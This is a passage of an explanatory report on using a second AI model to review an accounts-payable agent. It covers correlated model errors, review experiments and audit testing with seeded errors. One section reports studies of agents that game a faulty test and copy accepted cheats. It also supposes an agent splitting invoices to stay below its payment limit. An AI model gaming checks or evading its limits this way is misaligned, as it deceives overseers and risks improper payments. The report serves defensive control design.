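Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the first model accepts 10% of false invoices and the second accepts 5%. Out of 1,000 false invoices, both would accept five if their errors were independent, and 50 if the first model accepted every false invoice that the second did. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of about 0.25 between models' written answers. If the two models' errors had that correlation, both would accept about 21 false invoices,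 about four times as many as if their errors were independent.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with publicly available weights, from five families, on five sets of true and false claims. To compare families, they used two methods of reading a model's judgment from its internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy also mattered, so switching to a weaker reviewer from another family could do more harm than good. The models judged fixed claims, and the researchers suggest that errors may overlap more when one model reviews another's work.

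Adding more AI reviewers also helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to classify how pairs of sentences were related. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel provided about as much information as 2.2 independent voters. Kohli's equivalent figure for people on the same dataset was 5.8. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Some of these items were ambiguous, and Kohli treated the majority answer from 100 people as correct.

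*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on a set of mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 5.2%. That is only 17 problems, but no vote among the models could have solved them. A majority vote can also reject a correct answer that one model gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

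None of these studies involved payments, but they make it hard to defend multiplying two models' miss rates to conclude, for example, that models that miss 10% and 5% of errors would together miss only one error in 200.

### What a second model added in a review task

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, ran an experiment closer to reviewing an agent's work. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work, including programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. Some reviews used the same model in a new session and others a different model.

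| Reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| One by the same model | 56 of 150 (37%) |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 of 150 (43%) |
| Two by the same model | 64 of 150 (43%) |
| One by each | 85 of 150 (57%) |

The two models found partly different errors, so the mixed pair did better than two reviews by the original model. It did not clearly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 pieces of work available for that comparison, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a gap that chance could explain. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from using a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third developer, found 20% of the errors in an average session, compared with 27% for the original model.

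Even the mixed pair missed 65 errors. Fewer than 30% of GPT-5.4's findings matched a planted error, although some of the others may have been genuine faults. Song matched findings to errors automatically, without checking the method's accuracy by hand, and the mixed pair in the table was among the better combinations across several runs. The models also date from early 2026, so current ones may find more. The partial overlap between models' findings will probably hold up better than the percentages.

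### Agents that copy one another's cheating

A reviewer might also learn to cheat from the agents it checks. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on how cheating spreads among AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Agents running on the main model tested, gpt-5.6-luna, cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone.

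In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier work. When the record included a cheat labeled "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Models differed widely, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

The equivalent in accounts payable might be an agent that splits a large invoice into small ones to stay below its payment limit. If the software marks those payments as approved, other copies of the agent that read the payment history may do the same. Programming tasks are only a rough guide to how often this would happen.

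Vaid also made one agent a separate reviewer, which used the same model as the workers and decided whether to accept each piece of work. It approved only one of 172 cheats. A reviewer can therefore be useful even when it shares the workers' model, and a model that often cheats as a worker can be strict when its task is to judge.

This result has limited bearing on honest mistakes. The cheats broke an explicit rule, and the evidence was in the code the reviewer read. An invoice that both agents misread offers no such clue. Vaid also did not test whether the reviewer would become more lenient after seeing earlier cheats accepted.

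Past approvals may influence an AI reviewer's later decisions. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, only slightly above the 32% baseline. The company should therefore start each review in a new session and not show the reviewer past approvals.

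Rejecting a cheat also did not stop other workers from copying it. The reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of the 172 workers that then saw one in the shared record copied it. An accountant who counts only the payments the reviewer blocks could miss a growing number of attempts. Vaid proposes research on whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record would help. In the meantime, the company could store rejected payments where the accountant can read them and the payables agent cannot.

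### How an auditor could test an AI reviewer

Paragraph .47 of AS 2201 generally treats automated controls as lower risk. The PCAOB also allows "benchmarking" of entirely automated controls, because human failure does not usually cause them to break down. The auditor tests the control once and can rely on that result in later years without repeating the tests, but must confirm that the control has not changed and keep testing the general controls over program changes, access and computer operations.

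The evening program suits this approach because its fixed rules always treat the same data the same way. An AI reviewer may sometimes treat the same data differently, as the inconsistent answers in Jing's experiment suggest.

A company could lock the reviewer's model version, instructions and settings. That would prevent unnoticed changes, but the reviewer's answers could still vary, and the baseline would no longer apply once the vendor withdrew that version. Paragraph .47 also lists as risk factors the complexity of a control and the significance of the judgments it involves. An auditor would probably have to test an AI reviewer much as they test a person who exercises judgment, with a sample large enough to estimate how often it fails.

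Seeded errors, like those planted to test the accountant, make this possible. For the payables agent, the test could work as follows:

1. Staff prepare realistic false invoices in a test copy of the system, where no money can move.
2. The payables agent processes them, and staff keep the ones it wrongly accepts.
3. The reviewer checks those invoices, mixed with genuine ones, several times each.
4. Staff count the errors it misses, the genuine invoices it flags and the cases in which its answer changes.

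The second step matters most because it tests the reviewer on errors the agent has already missed. It also takes a lot of work. If the agent wrongly accepts one false invoice in ten, staff must prepare 500 false invoices to get 50 that the agent accepts.

With 20 wrong payments a month, the errors total $1.2 million a year before review. To keep the errors that get through below $500,000 a year, the reviewer must miss fewer than 42% of them. If it misses no more than 14 of 50 seeded errors on its first attempt at each, an auditor can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below that limit. A reviewer that misses 10% of errors would pass easily, while one that misses 80% would miss about 40 of the 50 and fail. The calculation assumes that the seeded errors resemble the real ones and that errors of different sizes are equally hard to spot.

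Staff should repeat the test when either model changes. A new version of the payables agent will make different mistakes, and an unchanged reviewer may be worse at catching them. In Emett's example of an AI system that monitors expenses, before a retrained version goes live, people compare it side by side with the old one, and both the control's owner and the reviewers sign off.

Between tests, the company can use a check proposed by Gorbett and colleagues that takes less work. The reviewer judges two opposite statements separately, such as "this charge is within the contract price" and "this charge exceeds the contract price". If it accepts both, the company can tell that it has made an error without knowing the right answer. The check cannot detect a reviewer that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, because a correct reviewer would also accept one and reject the other.

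### Choosing the second check

| Second check | Best suited to | Main weakness | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule program | Wrong accounts, missing orders and duplicate bills | Finds only what somebody wrote a rule for | Test each rule, then confirm that nothing has changed |
| Different AI model | Contract terms, emails and descriptions of services | Shares some of the agent's errors and raises false alarms | Seeded errors that the agent accepted, repeated after each model change |
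| Person | Telephoning suppliers and resolving disputed cases | Slow, and likely to miss rare errors | Planted errors and reperformance |

The company should use fixed rules wherever the test is a simple comparison, because persuasive wording in an invoice cannot change the result. Suppose the evening program catches 12 of the 20 errors each month. Even if the AI reviewer missed the other eight every month, they would total $480,000 a year, just below materiality. The company would still want to catch them, but its audit result would not depend on how independent the two models were.

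If the rules caught only six, the remaining 14 errors would come to $840,000 a year. The AI reviewer would then have to catch more than 40% of them, and the company would need seeded-error results showing that it could. The rules are more likely to catch so few at a company that buys mostly services, where few payments have a delivery record to check.

An AI reviewer also needs to be able to hold a payment, because a warning alone may go unread. A person should decide what happens to the payments it holds. If the reviewer flags 2% of genuine payments, that adds about 40 cases a month, or two each working day, which one accountant could investigate properly.
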